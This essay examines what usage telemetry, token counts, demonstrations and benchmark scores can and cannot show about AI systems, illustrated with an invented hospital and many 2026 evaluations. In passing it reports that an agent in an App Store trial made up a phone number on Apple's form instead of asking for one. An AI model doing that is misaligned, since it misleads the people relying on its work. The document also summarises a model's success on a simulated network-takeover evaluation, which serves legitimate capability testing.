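# What demonstrations, usage metrics and token counts show about AI systems, and how evaluators measure outcomes instead

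## Telemetry, outcomes and the three claims they are used to support

Telemetry is the data that a system records about its own operation. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, it usually covers how much text the system processed, how many people used it, which other programs it called and how long it ran. Most such systems today run on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large bodies of text. Their usage is usually measured in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or other small piece of data that the model reads or writes, and providers usually bill by the token. Companies publish these figures as signs of success, engineers use them to find faults, and managers, investors and journalists use them to judge whether the technology is any good.

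When a company offers something besides telemetry, it is often a benchmark score (a mark on a fixed set of test questions) or a demonstration (an example, chosen by the presenter, of the system doing a task). *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that static benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short tests reveal little about real-world performance.

*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for groups of AI agents (systems that take a series of steps on their own, such as searching files or running programs), collects telemetry that includes the agent's name, its input, output and total tokens, and a flag for success or failure. The token totals can be too low because some model calls in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, do not report their usage. The success flag can only reflect what the software around the agent was able to observe. That software can usually detect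 that a run ended without an error, but it mostly cannot detect whether the user's problem was solved.

A hypothetical hospital illustrates the remaining terms. Its doctors use an AI assistant to draft discharge letters, in which the hospital tells a patient's family doctor what happened and which medicines to continue. Each draft is an artifact, something the system has produced, whether or not anyone can use it. An outcome is a change in the world that the hospital wants to bring about or avoid, such as the patient taking the right medicines or returning to the emergency department because of the wrong ones. Because these outcomes are slow and expensive to observe, the hospital might instead track a proxy outcome, such as the share of letters that arrive within a day. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the assistant. Doctors would have written the letters themselves,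 perhaps later or with more care.

### Capability, safety and value

When someone at the hospital reports that the assistant "works", they could mean any of three things, and different facts would prove them wrong.

A capability claim is that a system can do a task at a given rate, for example that 98 of every 100 letters it drafts contain no medication error. A fair sample in which more than 2% of letters contain such an error would refute it. One perfect letter shown at a conference neither supports nor refutes the rate, because the audience doesn't know how many letters the system drafted.

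A safety claim is a claim that harms stay below a stated level. It is false if harms exceed that level, even if nobody noticed or reported them. For some safety claims, researchers have no accepted measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of evidence that people might lose control of AI systems, leaves out one standard check, agreement with an already validated measure, because no such measure exists for what it reviews.

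A value claim is that a system's benefits outweigh the time and money spent on it. The claim fails if correcting a draft takes longer than writing the letter from scratch, or if a paper template would have brought the same benefit for free.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. An assistant could draft letters very well for a hospital whose letters were already prompt and accurate, and so add nothing. It could save a lot of time overall but endanger the few patients on blood thinners. A system that does very little is often quite safe, but it also provides little benefit.

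### From resources to effect

Several steps connect the tokens an AI system uses to its effect on a patient: resources consumed, activity, artifacts, accepted work, outcomes, and finally effect compared with what would have happened otherwise. Measuring each later step requires information that the previous step does not contain.

Inferring activity from the resources used requires knowing what the tokens were used for. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a study of engineers at the software company JetBrains, cites earlier work in which half of the turns that coding agents took in real use were exploration or reasoning, with no editing. The paper adds that token counts depend on the model, on the harness (the software that feeds the model and carries out its actions) and on caching, the reuse of text already processed. The same job can therefore use very different numbers of tokens in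 two companies.

Showing that activity produced artifacts requires a record of what it left behind. An agent that read a patient's file for ten minutes and then crashed was active but produced nothing. Showing that the work was accepted requires a judgement from outside the system, such as a doctor responsible for the patient reading the draft, correcting it and signing it. The time this takes should be counted against any claimed value, but the assistant's own logs will usually miss it.

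A doctor's signature on a letter doesn't establish the outcome, because doctors skim and a signed letter can list the wrong dose. Evaluators have to find out what happened after the letter reached the family doctor and the patient, and that information is in another organization's records. Outcomes are easier to check in software, where programs can be run and tested immediately. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) contrasts a shallow log, which may hold only a final answer or a pass mark, with "deep telemetry", which also records test results, human interventions and the final outcome of the task. Deep telemetry can show more about outcomes, provided that someone has arranged to log them.

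The last step is to compare the outcome with a credible estimate of what would have happened without the assistant. If readmissions fall in the month after the assistant arrives, the cause may be two pharmacists the hospital hired that month. The glossary of the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* calls a plausible cause other than the programme under evaluation an "alternative explanation". Evaluators need the comparison to rule out such causes, and they have to choose it carefully. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), written for aid projects, notes that the comparison may be with a simpler chatbot, a human teacher or a paper form rather than with nothing. Trial designs, and proxies that researchers have checked against the real outcome, are meant to make this step affordable.

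The playbook has its own four levels of evaluation: whether the system performs as intended, whether people use the product, whether it changes what they think and do, and whether their lives improve. It treats use as necessary, because a product with perfect answers is worthless if nobody uses it, but notes that students can use a tutoring app heavily without learning. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026), from a research network that runs randomized evaluations of social programmes, says more bluntly that data on engagement, monitoring and technical performance cannot by themselves show that health, learning or income improved.

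### The inference from use

People who skip the chain usually reason like this:

1. People used the system a lot.
2. Whatever people use a lot works.
3. So the system works.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The trouble is the second premise, which hardly anyone states, and which stands in for several others.

The count has to reflect choice. High use may reflect the hospital's decision to make the assistant compulsory, and high token use may come from an agent stuck in a loop overnight. Users also have to be able to recognize bad output, which a doctor reading about her own patient often can and a patient reading medical advice often can't. They then need a reason to stop using the system and an alternative to switch to. The invented hospital meets this condition poorly, because it is the family doctor who suffers from a poor letter, and she has no say in whether the hospital keeps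 the assistant. The claim must also be about what users want from the system, and they must do better with it than they would have otherwise. Finally, "works" has to keep one meaning throughout the argument. Popularity is mostly evidence of value, so an argument that goes from popularity to safety uses the word in two senses.

When a programmer pays for a coding tool herself, sees within a minute whether the code runs, and renews her subscription for a third year, her renewal is fairly good evidence that the tool is worth its price to her. Defenders of usage figures have cases like this in mind, and they are right about them.

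Premise 2 is therefore better stated as a probability than as a law. The strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier heavy use is if the system works than if it doesn't. Suppose half of the tools offered to the hospital work, and 80% of those end up in heavy use. If doctors choose freely and can spot failures, perhaps only 10% of the tools that don't work are heavily used. Heavy use then raises the chance that a given tool works from 50% to about 89% (0.40 out of 0.45). If management imposes its purchases, perhaps 60% of the tools that don't work are heavily used too, and heavy use raises the chance only to 57% (0.40 out of 0.70). The percentages are made up, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Identical usage charts can differ greatly as evidence because of facts they don't show, such as whether doctors chose the tool.

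### Validity

Psychologists and education researchers have argued for a century about what test scores mean, and they use the term validity for how well a score supports what people conclude from it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from the professional standards for educational testing, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of a score for a proposed use. Validity is therefore a property of the interpretation. The paper quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

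The framework's worked example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That result is reasonable evidence that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, since expert reasoning also draws on common sense and adaptability, which contest problems barely test. In the framework's terms, textbook accuracy is a criterion, which one can measure directly, while mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstraction that one can only infer from other things. The wider the gap between what someone measured and what they claim, the more evidence the claim needs. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces the framework to three questions for officials: what is the claim, what did anyone test, and do the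 two match?

Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge a dissenting school, associated with the psychologist Denny Borsboom, that treats validity as a property of the test rather than of how its scores are interpreted. On this view, a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the score. The dispute changes little for telemetry. Token counts depend on how much text a model processes, so on Borsboom's account they measure that, but they still don't measure benefit.

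Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate four levels of measurement: the loose background concept ("the assistant helps doctors"), an explicit definition of it ("fewer minutes of doctors' time per correct letter, counting corrections"), the instrument (a timing study, a survey), and the resulting measurements. They say machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept to the instrument without defining the concept. Dashboards tend to work in the opposite order. The software logs a number because it is easy to log, and somebody attaches a concept to it afterwards.

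*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses models used in the United States to select patients for extra care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used the cost of care as a proxy. But cost depends on access to care as well as on illness, and Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. In the model that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected for the programme were Black. The selection would have been wrong even if every bill had been correct, because spending, like a token count, measures the resources used and was a poor measure of need.

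### One dashboard, line by line

The invented hospital has 1,000 doctors and discharges 12,000 patients a month. At the end of the month its managers receive this:

| Line | Figure | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 400 million | An estimate of the bill | That the tokens went on letters anyone needed |
| Weekly users | 600 doctors | That most doctors can reach the assistant and do open it | That they prefer it, or that it writes well |
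| Documents drafted | 9,000 | That the assistant produces letters in volume | That doctors signed them, or that they are correct |
| Hours saved, from a survey | 1,200 a week | That the doctors who replied feel faster | That the hospital gained 1,200 hours |
| Complaints | 3 | That at least three people objected | That few patients came to harm |

The token count is the best evidence on the page for the cost half of the value claim. It averages about 44,000 tokens per drafted letter, far more than any letter contains. The rest may come from the assistant reading long patient files, as it should, or from repeated failed attempts, and the total doesn't show which.

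Weekly user counts are more useful for diagnosing problems with adoption than for judging whether it has succeeded. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) treats activity counts as evidence of which stage of adoption a group of workers has reached, so a low figure is a reason to look for where adoption stalled. It prefers records of behaviour to self-report, and warns that the method assumes a person starts each interaction. If the hospital lets the assistant open automatically whenever a discharge is due, the number of users no longer shows how many people chose to use it.

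The 9,000 drafts would cover three quarters of the month's discharges if doctors asked for one draft per letter, but only a quarter if they typically asked for three before getting one they liked. The hospital could find out at very little cost by counting signed letters and recording how much the doctors altered the drafts.

The figure for hours saved needs the most scrutiny because it looks most like a measure of value. Suppose that 120 of the 600 users answered the survey and reported saving two hours a week on average. The dashboard multiplied two hours by all 600 users to get 1,200 hours a week. If the other 480 saved nothing, the total is 240 hours, and if some of them lost time, it is lower still. A bigger sample doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height. Repeated readings from an unbiased ruler average out to the truth, but men and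 women both overstate their height on dating websites, and men overstate it more. Doctors who enjoy a tool, or who know that their managers bought it, may overstate the time it saves in the same way. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also warn that AI systems can improve measures such as speed and token counts without improving people's skill. This is related to Goodhart's law, that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure.

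Three complaints in 9,000 drafts don't show that serious errors are rare, because a patient who receives the wrong dose may never learn that the letter was at fault. If one serious error in fifty leads to a complaint, three complaints are consistent with 150 serious errors, or about one draft in sixty. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026), on monitoring computer systems, requires that telemetry let its user tell whether silence means the system is healthy or the monitoring has a blind spot. The hospital's complaints line can't distinguish the two, but its managers could by having pharmacists check a random 200 letters.

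### The same standard for claims of no value

A lack of evidence that an AI system helped does not show that it failed to help. Token counts do not show whether the tokens did useful work or were wasted, and if nobody timed the doctors, it is unknown whether they saved time. If half of an agent's turns edit nothing, a critic may call that half wasted, but reading the code before changing it may be why the change was right. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* reports that no earlier study had estimated how much token consumption never leads to a commit, the step at which a programmer records a finished change. Without such an estimate, any claim that most of it was wasted, or that all of it was productive, was a guess.

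In the usage example, if duds end up in heavy use exactly as often as working tools do, the chance that a tool works stays at 50% whether its use is heavy or light. A measure can be evidence against a system only to the extent that a different result would have been evidence for it. Salaudeen and colleagues make a related point about benchmarks, arguing that a score that fails to establish reasoning may still support a narrower claim, so discarding it wastes evidence. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders to fit their demands to a product's stage and not to ask for impact evaluations too early, so a new product may have only usage data because it isn't ready for an impact evaluation.

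A measure that fails to show that a system is valuable does not show that it is worthless. Anyone who claims that the hospital's assistant is worthless needs the same kind of evidence as its vendor. They would need to show that letters, patient outcomes and doctors' hours were no better with the assistant than they would have been without it, using a comparison large enough to detect a difference worth paying for.

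## What a successful demonstration shows about capability

A demonstration such as the perfect discharge letter at the conference supports the claim that the assistant has produced a good letter at least once, but it can't establish a success rate.

Before a hospital can plan around a claim that a system succeeded at least once, the vendor has to add how often it succeeds, on which tasks, with how much human help and at what cost. "The assistant can write discharge letters" includes none of these details. The vendor could instead say, "Out of 200 letters picked at random, the assistant wrote 196 without a medication error, with nobody correcting it, for 40 cents each," which supplies all four and which a sceptic could check.

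### Selection among attempts

Suppose the assistant produces a letter good enough to show only 5% of the time, and the vendor keeps trying until one turns out well. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.05 and k = 50, the vendor has about a 92% chance of getting a letter to show. Even with a 1% success rate, 300 attempts give a 95% chance.

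A vendor whose assistant succeeds 98% of the time will almost always have a good letter to show too, so the letter on the screen hardly helps the audience tell the excellent assistant from the poor one. They would learn far more by picking a patient's file themselves and watching a single attempt, because the excellent assistant is about twenty times as likely as the poor one to pass that test.

This can happen even when presenters are honest. If fifty hospitals each try the poor assistant once, and only a hospital that gets a wonderful letter writes about it, readers are as likely to see a wonderful letter as if one presenter had made fifty attempts and shown the best.

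In 2026, people announced AI solutions to several open mathematics problems in quick succession. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator", since outsiders don't know how many problems the systems attempted. They credit the complaint to a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Tao also objected that the announcements often left out the computing cost, that outsiders couldn't tell how much human mathematicians had steered the search, and that part of a solution might already have been in the literature.

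### Three successes in ten

The simplest remedy is to publish the failures as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did so in April 2026 for a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, and that it did so in 3 of its 10 attempts.

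"Three in ten" describes the result much better than "it took over the network", but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A standard 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur about one time in forty, and three or fewer would be about as rare if it were 65%. The result is therefore consistent with a model that nearly always fails or one that succeeds more often than not.

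AISI also counted the steps completed in each run, and the model averaged 22. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The failed runs were therefore only a little better than an average run by the older model, and most of the difference between the two averages came from the three complete runs.

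AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. That increase is weak evidence of improvement, because two batches of ten attempts by an unchanged system with a true success rate near one half would differ by three or more successes about one time in four. The improvement may well be real, since the newer version also finished a network exercise that the earlier version had not finished.

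### Editing, hints and the software around the model

A success rate also depends on conditions that the audience may not know about. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about them in real time. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, the video's description mentioned that Google had sped up the responses. Google also admitted that the model had not been responding to voice or video at all.

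Gemini responded to photographs and typed text. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), Google's own account of the method, gives an example in which Gemini was shown a photograph of a fist and described a person knocking on a wooden door. Shown a photograph of two extended fingers, it described a symbol for the number two. Google's staff then supplied three hand photographs together, asked what the person was doing, and added "Hint: it's a game." Gemini answered that it was rock, paper, scissors.

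Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video a few days later, saying that "all the prompts and the model responses are real" and that Google had only shortened parts (Fortune, 2023). Her defence is fair for what Gemini did, which was to name the game from three well-chosen stills and a hint. But viewers had reason to believe that it could follow live video and speech, which is a different and harder task, and a person had done part of that task by picking the frames. The gap between the two abilities may have been smaller than critics assumed. The Decoder (2023), which had called the video staged, later accepted that the models had the underlying abilities needed for such a use.

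The conditions of a demonstration can change its result even when nobody edits anything. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score takes into account how many actions the player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, gives two headline scores for the same OpenAI model in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%.

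The difference comes from the harness. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run scored higher and cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Even with its reasoning setting switched off, the model scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, far above its best result under the Standard harness.

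Both scores are useful measures of the model's capability. A researcher comparing models from different companies needs the Standard harness score, because that harness is the same for every model. For a customer who will use Astra through OpenAI's own tools, the other score is more useful. ARC Prize now publishes both, labelled.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model tested on the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. The harness had also lowered the older model's score. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved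 all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The headline scores also involve some selection. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort and led with the best result for each harness. This matters little under the Provider Adapter, where every setting scored at least 96.7%. Under the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so someone who picked a setting because it sounded cheaper could have seen a far weaker system. The setting that scored 62.7% was also the least expensive of the six.

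Finally, the tasks limit what a success shows about capability. ARC Prize says it isn't calling Astra a general intelligence, because the games in its test have fixed rules and goals and the outside world mostly doesn't.

### A fixed list at a fixed price

Adamczewski and Bloom set out to measure how many open mathematics problems AI models solve out of a known number of attempts, a figure that had been missing. Bloom keeps a public catalogue of the hundreds of open questions left by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician. From the 652 still unsolved in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 that he considered difficult and interesting. The research organization Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no human guidance. A solution counted only if the model wrote it in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer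 can check.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Astra's whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution, including the failures.

Epoch then made further, less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once, for more than $220,000 in total, or at least $44,000 per solved problem. Epoch counts only the 2 in 68 as a benchmark score (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A press release that described the five proofs and quoted the $363 spent on the successful attempt at problem 548 could be accurate in every word and still lead readers to underestimate the average cost per solved problem by a factor of more than a hundred.

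The table gives Epoch's counts and costs for the repeated attempts, with 95% intervals calculated from the counts as if all attempts at a problem were alike.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 | 54% to 100% |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 | 40% to 100% |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 | 7% to 93% |
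| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 | 1% to 91% |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 | 1% to 91% |

Ten of the fourteen solutions came from just two problems, while 172 attempts at 56 other problems produced none. The 3% score is therefore an average over the list, not the chance of solving each problem. Astra could solve problem 74 almost every time and a few others some of the time, but for most of the list there is no sign that trying again helps. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k applies to one task at a time, so using p = 3% for every problem would underestimate Astra's chances on problem 74 and probably greatly overestimate them on most of the rest.

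OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so the software enforced the fixed budget using GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had actually spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and removed one solution, to problem 1, because it had cost $405. If the limit had been a little over $100 higher, the headline result would have been 3 of 68.

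### How often is often enough

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, expresses capability as a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that industry leaders, safety organizations and policy analysts widely cite METR's graph of these horizons. The most commonly quoted figure is the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes skilled people four hours.

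A 50% chance of success is enough for a warning but too low for a hospital, so METR also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter. Suppose that halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. A model with odds of 1 to 1 on a four-hour task would then have odds of 2 to 1 on a two-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a one-hour task, so its 80% horizon would be one hour. The 98% success rate that the hospital wants for its letters means odds of 49 to 1, which the model would reach only on tasks of about five minutes. The doubling rule is made up for this example, and the real relation has to come from data. But a model described as able to do four-hour tasks could be reliable enough for the hospital only on five-minute ones.

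Two very different systems can also have the same 50% success rate. One always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. Users of the first soon learn which tasks to give it, but users of the second have to check every result. Evaluators have to run each task more than once to tell the two systems apart.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, completed the same tasks. They ran each task five times, using the 165 questions in GAIA, which require web browsing and handling files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five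 runs scores 1, while four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04.

Consistency was low for all the models. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again under the same conditions. A broader reliability score, which also covers how well agents handle disturbances and predict their own success, improved only slightly over the two years, even though the models became much more accurate. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

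An agent that fails all five attempts also scores 1 for consistency, so a high score alone doesn't show that an agent is capable. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They tested only one harness per benchmark, and the results might differ with others. Still, their results fit what Epoch saw on problems 1, 548 and 571, where the same model solved a problem on one attempt and ran out of budget on the next.

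A system can succeed in a demonstration without being reliable. If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. A presenter needs only one success, whereas a hospital using the agent to discharge five patients needs all five.

Rehearsal widens the gap between a demonstration and ordinary use. Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning and found that many models did noticeably worse, though most of them coped well when a tool failed or returned an error. Someone preparing a demonstration will usually find out which wording works, but a doctor using the assistant for the first time won't have tested any.

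How reliable a system needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output but unacceptable when it acts alone. They suggest that coding assistants spread widely despite their unreliability partly because programmers look at the code before it takes effect.

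### When one success is enough

Selection makes demonstrations look weak as evidence of how often a system succeeds, but they are very strong evidence against a claim of impossibility. A single genuine case refutes the claim that no AI system can make a significant contribution to research mathematics, however many other attempts failed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* uses the term "existence proof" for the results that AI had achieved on open problems by July 2026.

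A demonstration is genuine only if the system did the task as described, no person supplied the decisive step, and the answer was not in the training data. The Erdős results do well on all three criteria because the problems were open, the agents worked without guidance, and a program checked the proofs. A video cut together from still images is not a genuine demonstration of the task viewers thought they saw.

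The possibility of repeated attempts makes a vendor's successful demonstration less impressive, but it makes a dangerous capability more worrying, because an attacker can also keep trying and use whichever attempt succeeds. At a 7% success rate, the low end of the interval for AISI's test, forty attempts would include at least one complete takeover about 95% of the time. The failed attempts would not make a small, badly defended network safe. A government therefore has reason to tell companies to install their security updates whether the rate is 7% or 65%.

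But the argument holds only if the attacker can fail and try again. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also started with a foothold inside the network. On a real, monitored network, defenders might stop the attack after the first clumsy attempt. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems and says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

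A low success rate is also good enough for beneficial uses if a machine can discard the failures. Failed proofs cost Epoch money but misled nobody, because Lean rejects wrong proofs automatically. If a doctor has to find the mistakes by reading every draft, each failure takes up her time, and any mistake she misses reaches the patient.

Kapoor and colleagues give the fullest defence of small-sample evidence. They propose open-world evaluations, in which an agent gets one or a few long, messy, real tasks and people study closely what it did. They argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate ability. Developers can train on any task precise enough to grade automatically, which inflates scores. And an agent that could do the job may fail because of a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) or a usage limit unrelated to the skill being tested. Large samples are necessary for estimating average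 performance. To find the limit of what an agent can do with enough resources, it makes more sense to spend the money on a few serious attempts and let people clear away incidental obstacles. Anthropic's experiment in having agents write a compiler cost about $20,000, so repeating it several hundred times would be impractical.

In their own trial, the team asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. The team attributed four of the interventions to Apple's rules or a software crash, and the other happened because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost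 only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

A benchmark would have recorded a pass, 1 out of 1, and left out details that matter to anyone deciding whether to trust such an agent. The logs show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshots contain formatting errors that Apple's reviewers let through.

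One success in one attempt is almost worthless as an estimate of a success rate, because it rules out only rates below about 2.5%. Kapoor and colleagues say that such tests can't rank models, that other teams will struggle to reproduce them, and that human help can make an agent look more independent than it was. Apple's reviewers also raised no serious objection, so the trial didn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection. But the team worried that app stores might soon receive large numbers of machine-made submissions, and one success was informative about that risk. They warned Apple four weeks before publishing.

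The weakest step in their argument is from "possible under favourable conditions" to "soon widespread". It sometimes holds, as when AISI's takeover rate rose from three in ten to six in ten with a newer version of the same model, if that rise was real. But in the reliability study, which shares several authors with the open-world paper, agents' capabilities improved over two years while their reliability improved little, which is a reason for caution. A single success justifies starting to prepare, but it doesn't reliably show when the ability will be common.

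### When a demonstration fails

People can just as easily read too much into a failed demonstration. If a system succeeds a quarter of the time, a journalist who tries it once has a 75% chance of seeing it fail, and someone who tries it ten times will see it fail every time about 6% of the time.

More attempts under the same conditions won't reveal a capability that those conditions are holding back. In July 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard suggested that the leading models couldn't get past the first level of that six-level game, but an existing model finished the game after OpenAI changed the harness. When Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other network exercise, a simulation involving industrial control systems, AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in an ordinary office part of the network. The newer version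 later finished the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts.

Sometimes the test is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. Accuracy was considerably higher across the board on the cleaned set than on the full one. In mathematics, a model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that wasn't yet in Lean's library.

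A low score on the Erdős list can go out of date quickly. Five models had produced 2 solutions among them at $300 a problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, 2026, many from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so it doesn't show that Astra could have found them. It does show that existing methods could solve many of the problems at a time when a 3% score might have suggested otherwise.

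Showing that a system can't do a task takes many attempts. When every attempt fails, the highest success rate still plausible at the 95% level is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. After ten straight failures, the exact limit is about 26%. To claim that a system succeeds less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 failures in a row, and the result applies only to the harness, budget and instructions the tester used.

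## Token counts as a measure of productive work

The hospital's count of 400 million tokens was good evidence of what the assistant cost, but of little else. In 2026, several of the largest technology companies used token counts to judge how productive their engineers were, and some ranked staff by them. Meta and Amazon had both closed their rankings by the end of May.

### What a token count adds up

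A token count usually combines input, output, reasoning and cached tokens. Input tokens are what the model reads, including its instructions, the user's request, any files and the conversation so far. Output tokens are what it writes. Reasoning tokens are the text that many newer models generate to work through a problem before they answer. Users often don't see them, but providers generally charge for them as output. Cached tokens are input reused from an earlier request, and they cost much less than new input.

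A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the software around it normally resends the whole conversation each time. Suppose the hospital's assistant starts with 13,000 tokens of instructions and patient notes and makes three requests per letter: one to list the medicines, one to check the doses and one to write. If the conversation grows by 1,000 tokens after each request, the model processes 13,000, then 14,000, then 15,000 tokens, for a total of 42,000 tokens of input. Adding 2,000 tokens of output gives the dashboard's 44,000 per draft. The letter itself might be 600 tokens, under 2% of the total.

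Coding agents take many more steps, and the number of tokens they reread grows faster than the number of steps. An agent that starts with *a* tokens and adds *b* at each step reads *na* + *bn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. With 20,000 tokens at the start and 2,000 more per step, 50 steps take 3.45 million tokens and 100 steps take 11.9 million. An agent that makes a wrong turn and has to undo it will therefore use many more tokens than one that gets the job right the first time. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that about 90% of the tokens used in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, are input.

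Two jobs with the same token count can also cost very different amounts. Suppose new input costs $3 per million tokens, cached input $0.30 and output $15, and the agent writes 500 tokens at each of its 50 steps. Without caching, the job costs about $10.70. If the provider caches everything the model has already read, the same job costs about $1.70, excluding any storage charge.

Companies have found their token bills hard to forecast. The Indian Express reports that the price of a token is falling while the cost of completing a task is rising. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* describes leaked audio in which executives at the consulting firm Accenture acknowledged that nobody could reliably predict what a given task would cost.

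If two assistants write equally good letters and one uses ten times as many tokens, a hospital should usually prefer the one that uses fewer. The extra tokens add to the cost, and the count alone doesn't show that they bring any benefit.

### The tokenmaxxing episode

"Tokenmaxxing" is slang for using as many tokens as possible, either because you believe more AI use means more work done or because you want to look good on a ranking of token use. Gergely Orosz wrote in an April 2026 issue of *The Pulse* that the earliest such ranking he knew of was built by the online shopping company Shopify in 2025. Microsoft has had one since January 2026.

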